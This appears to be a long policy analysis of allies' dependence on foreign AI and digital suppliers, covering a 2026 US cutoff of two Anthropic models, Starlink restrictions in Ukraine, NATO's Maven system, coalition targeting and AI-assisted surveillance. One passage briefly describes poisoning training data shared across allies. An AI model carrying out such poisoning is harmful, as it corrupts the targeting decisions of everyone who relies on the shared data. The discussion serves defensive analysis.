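The letter applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not require it to cut off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that all its other models would stay available. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost the two new models without warning and, in most cases, had no remedy under their contracts.

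Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic later tested a range of models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a strong tool away from allied defenders, while attackers could still get the capability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading.

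### The legal grounds

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rule-making. The department does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it had sent them fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular customers in China. The breadth of this restriction was new, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

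Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could do, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In this case, that included the staff of Canadian hospitals and British banks.

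The law's reach depends on what counts as the export, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities. The model's weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign employees. Dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs, which was the point in dispute. The third possibility is that any use of the running model from abroad is an export, but Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that the law covers this. Rozenshtein considers the order plausible overall, but the part that hurt allies had the weakest legal basis.

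Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it had a contractual right to use the model. Commerce lifted the controls anyway a week later, leaving little for the court to vacate.

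### Exemptions and restoration

The controls ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Tech Policy Press). The letter did not cover Fable 5. Around 100 organisations regained Mythos, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that they were all American. French banks therefore remained cut off, even though a French engineer at a listed American bank could use the model again.

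Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the letter arrived. Foreign access to Mythos took longer, and on 1 July Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which international partners could have it.

Anthropic restored Fable with a newly trained filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power for testing. Allied governments had no part in this settlement, although their defenders would have to work with the new filter.

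On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before offering them more widely. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. If such approval becomes normal, an ally could be denied a model without any public order, because the company would never offer it.

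### How allied governments reacted

French politicians across the political spectrum saw the episode as a warning about dependence on American AI. Jordan Bardella, on the nationalist right, called it a matter of national sovereignty and urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Gabriel Attal, a centrist former prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started". President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The European Commission's spokesperson responded more calmly, saying that Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

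Politicians in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands raised similar concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. In South Korea, Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported on allies' alarm, with a headline about whether the United States saw them as enemies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, on the oddity that the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

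Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington in an open letter to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between American and allied cyber defenders had survived, thanks to years of joint operations. At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. The scheme would give some allies more secure access, but the countries left out would have more reason to worry.

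### Satellite links, images and intelligence

The June order removed commercial tools in peacetime, but Ukraine has lost military support while fighting a war. It has no defence treaty with the United States, though it has relied on American intelligence and satellite communications throughout the war. In an early case in 2022, explosive sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate Starlink in that area. Gupta stresses that Ukraine could not compel him to do so.

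In March 2025 the US government openly paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The events of October 2026 were much harder to interpret. On the weekend of 10 and 11 October, the Trump administration warned that it could suspend intelligence sharing, and European purchases of American weapons for Ukraine, if Kyiv did not stop its long-range strikes on Russian energy facilities. *Ukraine says SpaceX restricted Starlink services, disrupting military operations* (Butenko, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the 13th Trump insisted the United States was still sharing intelligence, and that later that day President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Ukraine's partners had given no early warning of a deadly missile attack on a Kyiv power plant.

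The next morning, Ukrainian soldiers found restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which they need to stay in contact with fast-moving drones. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. An anonymous White House official denied that the administration was involved. Ukraine's defence ministry thought on the 15th that the system was working again, but on the 23rd defence officials were still contradicting Trump's claim that the limits were gone, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026).

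Full speed returned on Saturday 24 October. Musk then admitted that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, the civilian service, saying Ukrainian forces had violated its terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. He still maintained that the government controlled whatever had happened to Starshield, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian officials denied violating the terms. No one has publicly admitted restricting Starshield, and a US senator has called for the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

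This is the best evidence so far that a supplier could plausibly deny using Gupta's soft kill switch, though it concerns bandwidth rather than a model. Slower links were easy to measure. Users might need weeks of testing to discover that a targeting model had become 5% less accurate, and they would still have to show that someone had degraded it on purpose.

It is less clear how much damage the slowdown did. A Ukrainian military source said the complications were substantial and affected the front line, but that Ukrainian forces had been preparing for something like this. The newsletter that published *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) also reported that the share of Russian drones Ukraine intercepted fell only minimally during the slowdown. Civilians seem to have been worse affected by the missing warnings. On several nights that month, people in Kyiv heard explosions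 before any alert. Lastovyria notes that, unlike in 2025, no official confirmed a cut-off of intelligence for military missions.

A government can also withhold information from everyone at once. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs, at the White House's request, indefinitely withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, except in urgent or otherwise approved cases. This would have mattered little to a partner with its own satellites or good access to American intelligence, but a partner that bought its images commercially lost its independent view of a war that might spread to it and had to rely on what Washington chose to share.

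### China's draft controls

China can also deny access. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

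The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order. Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using a model on American servers. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A partner of China would therefore need Beijing's approval to run a restricted model in its own data centre. It could send questions to a model on Chinese servers without approval, but a Chinese company would be able to see them.

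The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. No government can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can restrict future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, warn that states treating Chinese open-weight models as insurance against a cutoff by Washington could lose access to new models if Beijing changes its mind about releasing them, for example after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

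### When borrowing pays

Suppose a borrowed AI system is worth 100 points to a state when it works, and the best system the state could build itself is worth 60. Nobody can switch off the home-built system. If q is the chance of having access to the borrowed system in a crisis, that system is worth 100q on average, so borrowing is better only if q is above 60%.

Now give the state a fallback worth 20 points, such as an older model on its own computers. Borrowing then pays if

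100q + 20(1 − q) > 60, or q > 50%

More generally, if B, H and F are the values of the borrowed, home-built and fallback systems, the threshold is (H − F) / (B − F). A better fallback lowers the threshold.

The value of a fallback depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a harder test, exploiting recent flaws in a browser engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

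Average yearly access is a poor basis for deciding whether to borrow, because it treats every day as equally important. The June outage lasted eighteen days, about 5% of a year, so access to Fable 5 would have averaged 95%, far above either threshold. But a supplier state could cut off access because its ally has gone to war. Power cuts don't usually start for that reason, so a yearly average suits them better than it suits political decisions.

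If a state fights one 30-day war in ten years and its supplier cuts access once, for 18 days, access averages 99.5% over the decade. A cut that falls at random will probably miss the war. But if the supplier cuts access because it dislikes how the state is fighting, all 18 days fall within the war, and the state has access on only 12 of the 30 days, or 40%. The borrowed system is then worth an average of 40 points during the war, or 52 with the fallback, and the home-built system would have been better in both cases. Ukraine's troubles in October 2026 followed this pattern, starting within days of an American warning about its choice of targets.

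Wars in which supplier and customer agree matter less to the calculation, because the supplier has strong reason to keep the system running and may also send its own forces. When their interests diverge, the customer may have to fight with little help, so it needs the system most when q is lowest.

Even a good estimate of q can leave out some of the harm of depending on a supplier, because a supplier that threatens a cut may get what it wants without carrying it out. A state that gives up a planned operation to keep its satellite links never loses access, but it ends up with a worse defence policy than it would have chosen. On the other hand, 60 points is a generous value for most states' home-built systems. If a state's own system would be worth only 30, borrowing is the better choice at any q above 30%, or above 12.5% with the fallback. A small country may therefore be right to borrow even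 from a supplier it does not much trust.

### How much the June outage shows

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the June order was not a "kill switch" against Europe. The administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, which would have affected Americans as well. When that failed, export control was the only strong legal tool immediately available, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for ordering production, not stopping it. Americans also lost access to the models.

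This is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos and allied ones had to wait. The government may have started by vetting the companies it knew best. But the official who spoke to Axios had said at the outset that the model should stay locked until the US government had strengthened its own national-security systems. That priority was reasonable for Washington, but it meant a longer wait for allied agencies trying to repair their own networks, even if nobody intended harm. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, and the precedent stands whatever the motive, because Commerce now knows that one letter can remove a frontier model worldwide within hours.

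The harm to the supplier should make another cutoff less likely. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion, and the order gave them reason to doubt that it could keep selling its best models. Rozenshtein thinks the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the order justified doubts about the United States as a partner. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace Palantir with a French supplier, though a change of that size was probably under way before the Fable order.

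These losses may explain why the cutoff lasted 18 days and not six months, but they did not prevent it. The company and its shareholders bear most of the commercial cost, while the officials who sign the order are responsible for national security. A government that thinks it is preventing a disaster or ending a war will probably accept some lost sales.

Few allied networks depended on Fable or Mythos for their safety, which is the best argument against alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski, who take the risk of a cut-off seriously, point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Even the AI-run campaign of 2025 relied on such weaknesses. An agency with those problems could do more for its security in 18 days by fixing them than by using Mythos.

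But Woodward and Rogoyski expect the exposure to grow as models improve. AI help for attackers is already getting cheaper. In the British cyber centre's tests, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about £65, and the best public models completed more than half of it. If defenders lost access to their models for two or three weeks, their staff would have to handle such attempts without them, while attackers using open-weight models would keep theirs.

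## Shared command systems and decisions in a coalition

An ally's AI can cause problems for its partners even if no one switches it off. Allies who fight together have to combine their forces, intelligence and political decisions, but each may use different software, or none. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) examined the resulting difficulties five years before NATO bought its own AI command system. Most of the paper's argument still holds, though some of it looks different now that NATO has the system.

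### Unequal means and guarded data

Lin-Greenberg expected alliances to divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots", much as NATO did with precision-guided bombs in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign. Many members had few of these bombs, or had crews who had not trained with them, so a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign. If AI becomes as necessary for fighting as those bombs were, the well-equipped members will again do more of the work and resent it, while the others will be unable to do more. In 2020, many of NATO's poorer members were still spending their money on updating Cold War equipment.

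A rich country can also lack military AI by choice. In an Ipsos poll that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany both host large US garrisons, and their governments might object if US forces used such weapons on their territory.

Even well-equipped allies need each other's data. A program that recognises missile sites is trained on pictures of known ones, and an ally that borders the rival may have the best pictures. Intelligence services usually protect themselves by sharing only finished reports without the technical details. But training a model takes raw files in bulk, which can show a partner exactly what a satellite or listening station can and cannot detect. During the Vietnam War, American officials held intelligence back from South Vietnam because they feared that communist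 sympathisers would pass it on and that it would reveal American plans that Saigon disliked. More recently, Turkey may have used intelligence it received for the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria.

Military data is also fragmented. When Lin-Greenberg was writing, the US military kept its own drone video on several networks in different formats, and contractors treated much of the data from their sensors as company property. Each of NATO's 32 members has its own version of this problem.

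Cryptography offers a partial solution. In secure multiparty computation, several parties feed secret inputs into a shared calculation and see only the result. NATO members could contribute satellite images and get back a list of likely targets without seeing each other's images. But they couldn't easily inspect a partner's images for errors or sabotage. An attacker can "poison" training data by adding false examples or corrupting real ones. Researchers who did this to a program that reads road signs made it mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In an alliance, the attacker only has to break into the member with the weakest security, and the damage can spread to every member that uses the shared data.

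### Time, trust and deception

Lin-Greenberg also argues that AI will leave allies less time to consult. In a 2019 American exercise, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship that it could not identify. The network automatically sent another sensor to take a closer look, picked the best available weapon and passed the target data to a nearby destroyer. An alliance would have to consult several governments during that sequence.

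The argument is only half right, though. Let W be the time for which a target stays exposed, d the time needed to find and identify it, and s the time the strike takes. The time left for consultation is

T = W − d − s

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes. Without AI, the allies need 15 minutes to identify it and 4 to strike it, which leaves 1 minute to consult each other. If their own AI cuts those times to 3 and 2 minutes, they have 15 minutes to consult. But if the rival also uses AI and moves the launcher after 8 minutes, the allies have only 3 minutes to consult.

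AI software can propose more targets than allies have time to discuss. Officers who spend five minutes on each target with an ally's representative can clear 12 an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour, they can spend one minute on each or approve 48 without consulting the ally. Allies can save time by agreeing beforehand on kinds of target that either may strike alone, but this suits tank columns better than nuclear-capable launchers, which are the targets governments most want a say over.

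Allies may also trust the same software to different degrees. A commander can ask a human analyst to justify a conclusion, but it is hard to tell how a neural network reached one. In a 2018 survey, 13% of Japanese and 17% of South Koreans said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 40% of Poles. The respondents were members of the general public, polled before chatbots became common, so the survey is weak evidence of what allied officers think today. The head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command also had doubts, saying in 2019 that AI was not yet good enough to rely on for analysing drone video.

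Adversaries can exploit mistrust between allies with deepfakes, realistic forgeries of a person's voice or image. In 2019 criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Officers in a coalition headquarters might be easier to fool, because they may never have met the foreign commander apparently giving the order, but they can call back to check. A fake video of a president saying that a small ally isn't worth a war would be harder to deal with. It would sound plausible because allies already fear abandonment and Trump publicly questioned the defence of some NATO members in 2018.

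### One target, two answers

An invented example shows how these problems combine. Allies A and B are defending B's border and have agreed to strike targets across it only if both consent. A drone films a long vehicle parked beside a barn. In this area, one in five such vehicles is a missile launcher and the rest are fuel lorries.

A's system raises an alert for 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries, and B's for 80% of launchers and 20% of lorries. This time, only A's system raises an alert.

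Before either result, the odds of a launcher are 1 to 4. A's alert is nine times as likely for a launcher as for a lorry, so it raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. B's system gives no alert for 20% of launchers and 80% of lorries, so the absence of an alert from B divides the odds by four. If the two systems make their mistakes independently, the combined odds are 9 to 16, or 36%. An officer who sees only B's result would put the odds at 1 to 16, or about 6%.

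The allies also weigh the consequences differently. If destroying a launcher has value G and hitting a lorry by mistake does harm H, a strike is worthwhile when the probability that the target is a launcher exceeds H / (G + H). If A judges the harm equal to the gain, it needs a probability above 50%. If B judges the harm to be four times the gain, because the retaliation would fall on its towns, it needs a probability above 80%.

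| What the commanders know | Chance of a launcher | A's choice | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's alert | 69% | Strike | Hold |
| Only B's missing alert | 6% | Hold | Hold |
| Both results and both error rates | 36% | Hold | Hold |
| The same, but B's system cannot recognise this launcher | 69% | Strike | Hold |
| Both systems raise an alert | 90% | Strike | Strike |

If each commander trusts only their own country's system, A's estimate is 69% and B's is 6%, and each will probably think the other is unreasonable. If they share their systems' error rates as well as the results, they both arrive at 36% and hold fire.

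Suppose that the rival's launchers are a new type, which A has photographed by satellite without sharing the pictures. B's system raises an alert for only 20% of them, the same rate as for lorries. The lack of an alert is therefore not evidence either way, and the right estimate goes back up to 69%. To convince B's commander, A would have to explain within a few minutes what its satellite has seen, which is the kind of secret that allies keep from each other. Even if convinced, the commander would refuse, because 69% is below the 80% that B requires. Better data can bring the two estimates together, but B would still set a high threshold because its towns are near the border.

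A then has to lose the target or break the agreement. If A strikes alone, B may face the retaliation anyway.

### NATO's Maven system

NATO could avoid some of these disputes by giving its headquarters the same software and data. On 25 March 2025, its Communications and Information Agency finalised the purchase of MSS NATO, a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations.

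Like the American original, MSS NATO supports intelligence, planning and targeting. It turns data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield, and officers can use language models and other kinds of AI to work with it. NATO took six months from outlining the requirement to buying the system, one of the fastest purchases in its history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The announcement mentions no rival bids. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising its forces, told Politico that the alliance wanted an off-the-shelf product already in American use because that was the fastest option. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* quotes him as saying that Palantir had "no real competitor" that could deliver something similar quickly enough.

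This explains the speed, but it also weakened NATO's bargaining position, because a buyer in a hurry with one plausible supplier cannot demand much. NATO's announcement gave no price, but Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a digest of a Euronews report, puts the deal at €480 million.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) explains that this means the system met all the requirements Allied Command Operations had set. Meeting them does not show whether NATO's commanders now make better decisions. A separate NATO board cleared the system for the alliance's classified network, so staff can use it in real missions as well as exercises. NATO plans to extend it to the headquarters below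 SHAPE.

MSS NATO largely addresses Lin-Greenberg's first worry. A member with no military AI of its own can benefit from the system through the NATO headquarters that would command its troops. NATO can also set common data formats once, instead of each pair of members having to negotiate them.

But allies that share a system can lose the independent check that a second system provides. In the example, two alerts from independent systems raised the probability of a launcher to 90%. If both allies run A's model on the same film, the second alert only repeats the first, and the true probability is still 69%. Commanders who count the second alert as independent confirmation will wrongly think the probability has passed B's threshold of 80%. Poisoned data in a shared system would also reach every ally using it at once.

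The software allows some protection because, according to SHAPE, it supports any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta, with more to come. Headquarters staff could run two models on the same image and treat a disagreement as a warning. This works less well if both models were trained on the same images, because they may make the same mistakes.

With several models, NATO can also lose one, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026, without losing the whole platform. NATO is in a fairly strong position on data too, since the system runs on its own classified network. Its position on updates is less clear, because SHAPE and the NCIA have announced the purchase and the milestones but haven't explained who writes and tests new versions, or whether NATO could repair the software without Palantir. Palantir presumably writes the new versions, and NATO's accreditation process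 should let it refuse one.

### What "no kill switch" covers

The Starshield restrictions in Ukraine in October 2026 made these questions urgent for European governments. On 21 October Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, gave them "categorical reassurance" that customers had full operational control of the software they had bought. He told Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, that neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off". Customers could also run the system without Palantir staff, and many did.

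Mosley's claim is believable as far as remote shutdown goes. A developer can lose control of software once it runs on a customer's closed network, as a US court found with Claude at the Pentagon. But Mosley has a product to sell, so governments should check such a promise themselves before depending on it in a war.

Even if the promise holds, an American order could stop Palantir from sending updates or helping with repairs, because US export controls cover software and technical assistance as well as hardware. MSS NATO would keep running, but after a year or two it might not be able to read data from a new radar, and Palantir could not fix any security hole that an enemy found. Mosley's statement also does not cover whether a customer may keep using the software after the contract ends.

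Palantir also cannot guarantee what Maven will show. The system needs data from sensors, and many European forces get much of their satellite intelligence from the United States. If Washington withheld it, the software would still work, but its map would show less. Nor can Palantir guarantee access to any AI model in the system that runs on someone else's servers. What US law lets Washington read is a separate problem.

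### National choices

Each government still has to decide what its own forces will use, and Europe's largest military powers have gone different ways.

Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026. The five years begin only when the cyber forces command puts the system into service. The system, code-named Saturn, will combine information from drones, satellites and radars, pick out and classify objects, and help staff choose targets. The ministry says the data will stay on Polish military infrastructure and the supplier will have no access and no way to shut the system down remotely, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026).

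Polish intelligence services checked the product, and the General Staff and several commands studied whether it met the army's needs. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) attributes these details to *Polska Zbrojna*, a magazine run by a publishing institute under the defence ministry. Outsiders can't tell how thorough the checks were. Demonstrators who marched on the presidential palace in early November had asked for a public, independent audit and a parliamentary debate before any signing. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, warned that the deal would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives.

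Poland's terms directly address the fear of a kill switch but, at least as the ministry has described them, cover updates less fully. American export law still applies to American software, even though the seller is Palantir's Polish subsidiary.

Britain has made Palantir an industrial partner as well as a supplier. Under an agreement of September 2025, the company planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country and make London its European headquarters for defence. It would also work with the armed forces on intelligence analysis, planning and targeting. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, opportunities in British defence might be worth up to £750 million over five years, so that often-quoted figure is not the price of a contract. The jobs and investment give Britain some influence over Palantir, but they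 also make the company harder to drop. The government promised that military data would remain sovereign but made no such promise about the software.

Germany has decided not to use Maven. In April 2026 the head of its cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that each customer decides whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who did would be citizens of that country with security clearance. This may not satisfy a general who objects to company employees of any nationality. *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026) reported that by September the German armed forces were looking at offers from 30 companies and planned to introduce an alternative in 2027. France has also kept Maven out of its forces, and Fox and Lion says that France has built a system called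 Arcadia. In November, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported that other European militaries were looking for alternatives too.

Lin-Greenberg's division of countries into haves and have-nots now looks odd. The 2020 paper listed Germany among the countries with the money, industry and institutions to adopt military AI, and predicted that opaque algorithms would cause mistrust. Six years later, Poland has bought a system while Germany is still choosing one, held back by mistrust of the supplier. A have-not can now buy the capability it lacks if it accepts dependence on the supplier.

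Germany and France still have some exposure to Maven through NATO. A German general commands the NATO training centre that used MSS NATO in its 2026 exercise, and SHAPE's vice chief of staff is French. In a war, German troops under NATO command could receive plans and targets from software that their own army refused to buy. Germany's national system would have to exchange data with Maven quickly and accurately.

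This puts pressure on the other allies to buy the same product. When Poland's military chose Maven, it considered how well the system would work with NATO's commands, Rzeczpospolita reports. Each new national customer makes Maven a little more attractive to the next. Farrell and Newman say hubs form this way.

The European Conservative reports that Vandier considers full technological independence unrealistic in the short term. European states should aim first for control over their data, their intellectual property and their decisions about sharing. That sounds achievable, and Poland's contract seems to provide some of this control. But the contract leaves Palantir in charge of how the software develops, which matters more the longer a war lasts. If war comes before Germany's alternative is ready, German forces will not depend on Palantir in this way, but they will lack finished software.

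### Diverging rules

Allies that share software may have different rules for using it. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI. Its use must be lawful, and people must remain responsible and accountable for it. Systems should be explainable and traceable, reliable, and governable, meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the systems off. Members should also try to reduce bias.

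European governments assumed that American policy would stay within this consensus, and that weapons they bought from the United States would comply with it. *Europeanising NATO* (ICDS, 2026), published by a defence think tank in Tallinn, argues that both assumptions have become unsafe. According to the paper, the second Trump administration dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's policy because of competition with China. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and NSPM-11 put speed first, whereas Europeans care more about introducing AI safely and accountably.

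The assurance and accountability pillars of NSPM-11 cover much of the same ground as NATO's principles, though NATO's demand for explainability has no obvious counterpart there. The two differ more in what happens when a principle slows things down. Some allies will want restrictions that go beyond the law, but these have little chance of surviving under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. A January 2023 revision kept the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. But this wording does not require a person to approve each strike, so an American weapon could comply with the directive and still break an ally's stricter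 rule. Because the directive concerns weapons, software that only proposes targets to a human officer falls largely outside it, even if the officer approves almost every proposal.

Diplomacy has not closed the gap. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but it did not sign the declaration that 35 states signed at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. The declaration is not binding, so the decision not to sign changed no American rules. But allied officials who want Washington to accept common limits cannot cite the declaration as one the United States has endorsed.

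### Sharing a target list

These differences matter in practice when A and B work from one list of targets. Suppose A accepts a target once its software has proposed it and an officer has approved it, while B also requires an analyst to check the original images. The day's list has 100 targets, and each ally has enough aircraft to strike 50. B's analysts have had time to check only 30.

B strikes those 30 and A strikes 50 of the rest. Twenty targets remain, even though B has idle aircraft. A may see this as a repeat of Kosovo, with one ally leaving the hard work to another, although the cause this time is a rule rather than a shortage of bombs. B may think A is striking targets nobody has properly examined.

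In coalition air operations, national representatives known as "red card holders" can refuse missions for their own forces. This keeps B's pilots within B's rules, but it gives B less control over how its data is used. That data may already have helped A's software find a target that B then declines to strike. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it. B's lawyers would therefore want to know which of B's images or radar tracks led to each strike. In a large shared system, they may not be able to find out unless the software keeps a record, which is a good practical reason for NATO's principle of traceability.

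The list also needs to show how each target got on it. An officer in B who sees a red symbol on a map can't tell from the symbol whether three analysts confirmed the target last night or a model proposed it four minutes ago. If A's software drops that information when it passes the target on, B can apply its own rule only by repeating the whole check, which uses up the time the shared system was supposed to save.

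The allies could apply B's rule to the whole list, but then they would strike 30 targets that day instead of 80. A would be unlikely to accept this for long, especially if it supplied most of the aircraft and the software. The allies could instead keep separate lists and each follow its own rules, but they would lose some of the common picture that NATO bought Maven to provide.

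## Surveillance, hacking and code-breaking between allies

Allies also collect information that their partners never meant to give them, and the partners may not know what has been taken. In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States, had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The same week *The Guardian* published an NSA memo, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, about monitoring the phones of 35 world leaders. Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. In January 2014 President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national-security purpose, but the promise did not cover their ministers and advisers. It later emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had also spied on allies.

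The memo's admission that listening to those phone numbers had produced "little reportable intelligence" matters more now than it did then. Recording calls was fairly easy, but somebody still had to listen to them and pick out anything worth reporting.

### Searching the backlog

Language models can now do much of the work of analyzing intercepted calls. Software transcribes and translates the calls, and analysts can ask a model questions about the whole collection, such as which officials in a ministry oppose an arms purchase and what might change their minds. Analysts no longer have to guess which phones will be interesting.

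Suppose that an agency holds two million recorded calls from an ally's ministries, averaging five minutes each. An analyst who listens for 1,500 hours a year would need 111 years to get through them. At one cent a minute, software could process them all for $100,000. If only 200 of the calls matter, and the model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it will flag about 20,200 calls, of which 180 matter. That is a dreadful hit rate, but one analyst could listen to every flagged call in little more than a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

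An ally that is spied on can lose a lot even if it is never attacked. Suppose B would pay up to 80 to keep A's troops on its soil, and A would accept as little as 40. They might settle near 60 if neither knows the other's limit, but if A has read B's cabinet papers, it can ask for 79.

Mistakes are also dangerous, because a model that misses a joke or invents a quotation can make a loyal partner look treacherous, and the partner can't correct a report it doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose which targets they use such tools on, so outsiders can only infer how much allies use them on each other.

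### Legal routes to an ally's data

American agencies have several ways to get at foreign data, and public debate often mixes them up.

| Route | Purpose | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act (2018) | Evidence for criminal cases, from companies under US jurisdiction | Usually a judge, for each warrant |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | Foreign intelligence, with the compelled help of US companies | A special court approves the yearly programme, but not each target |
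| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Foreign intelligence, mostly collected abroad | The executive branch |

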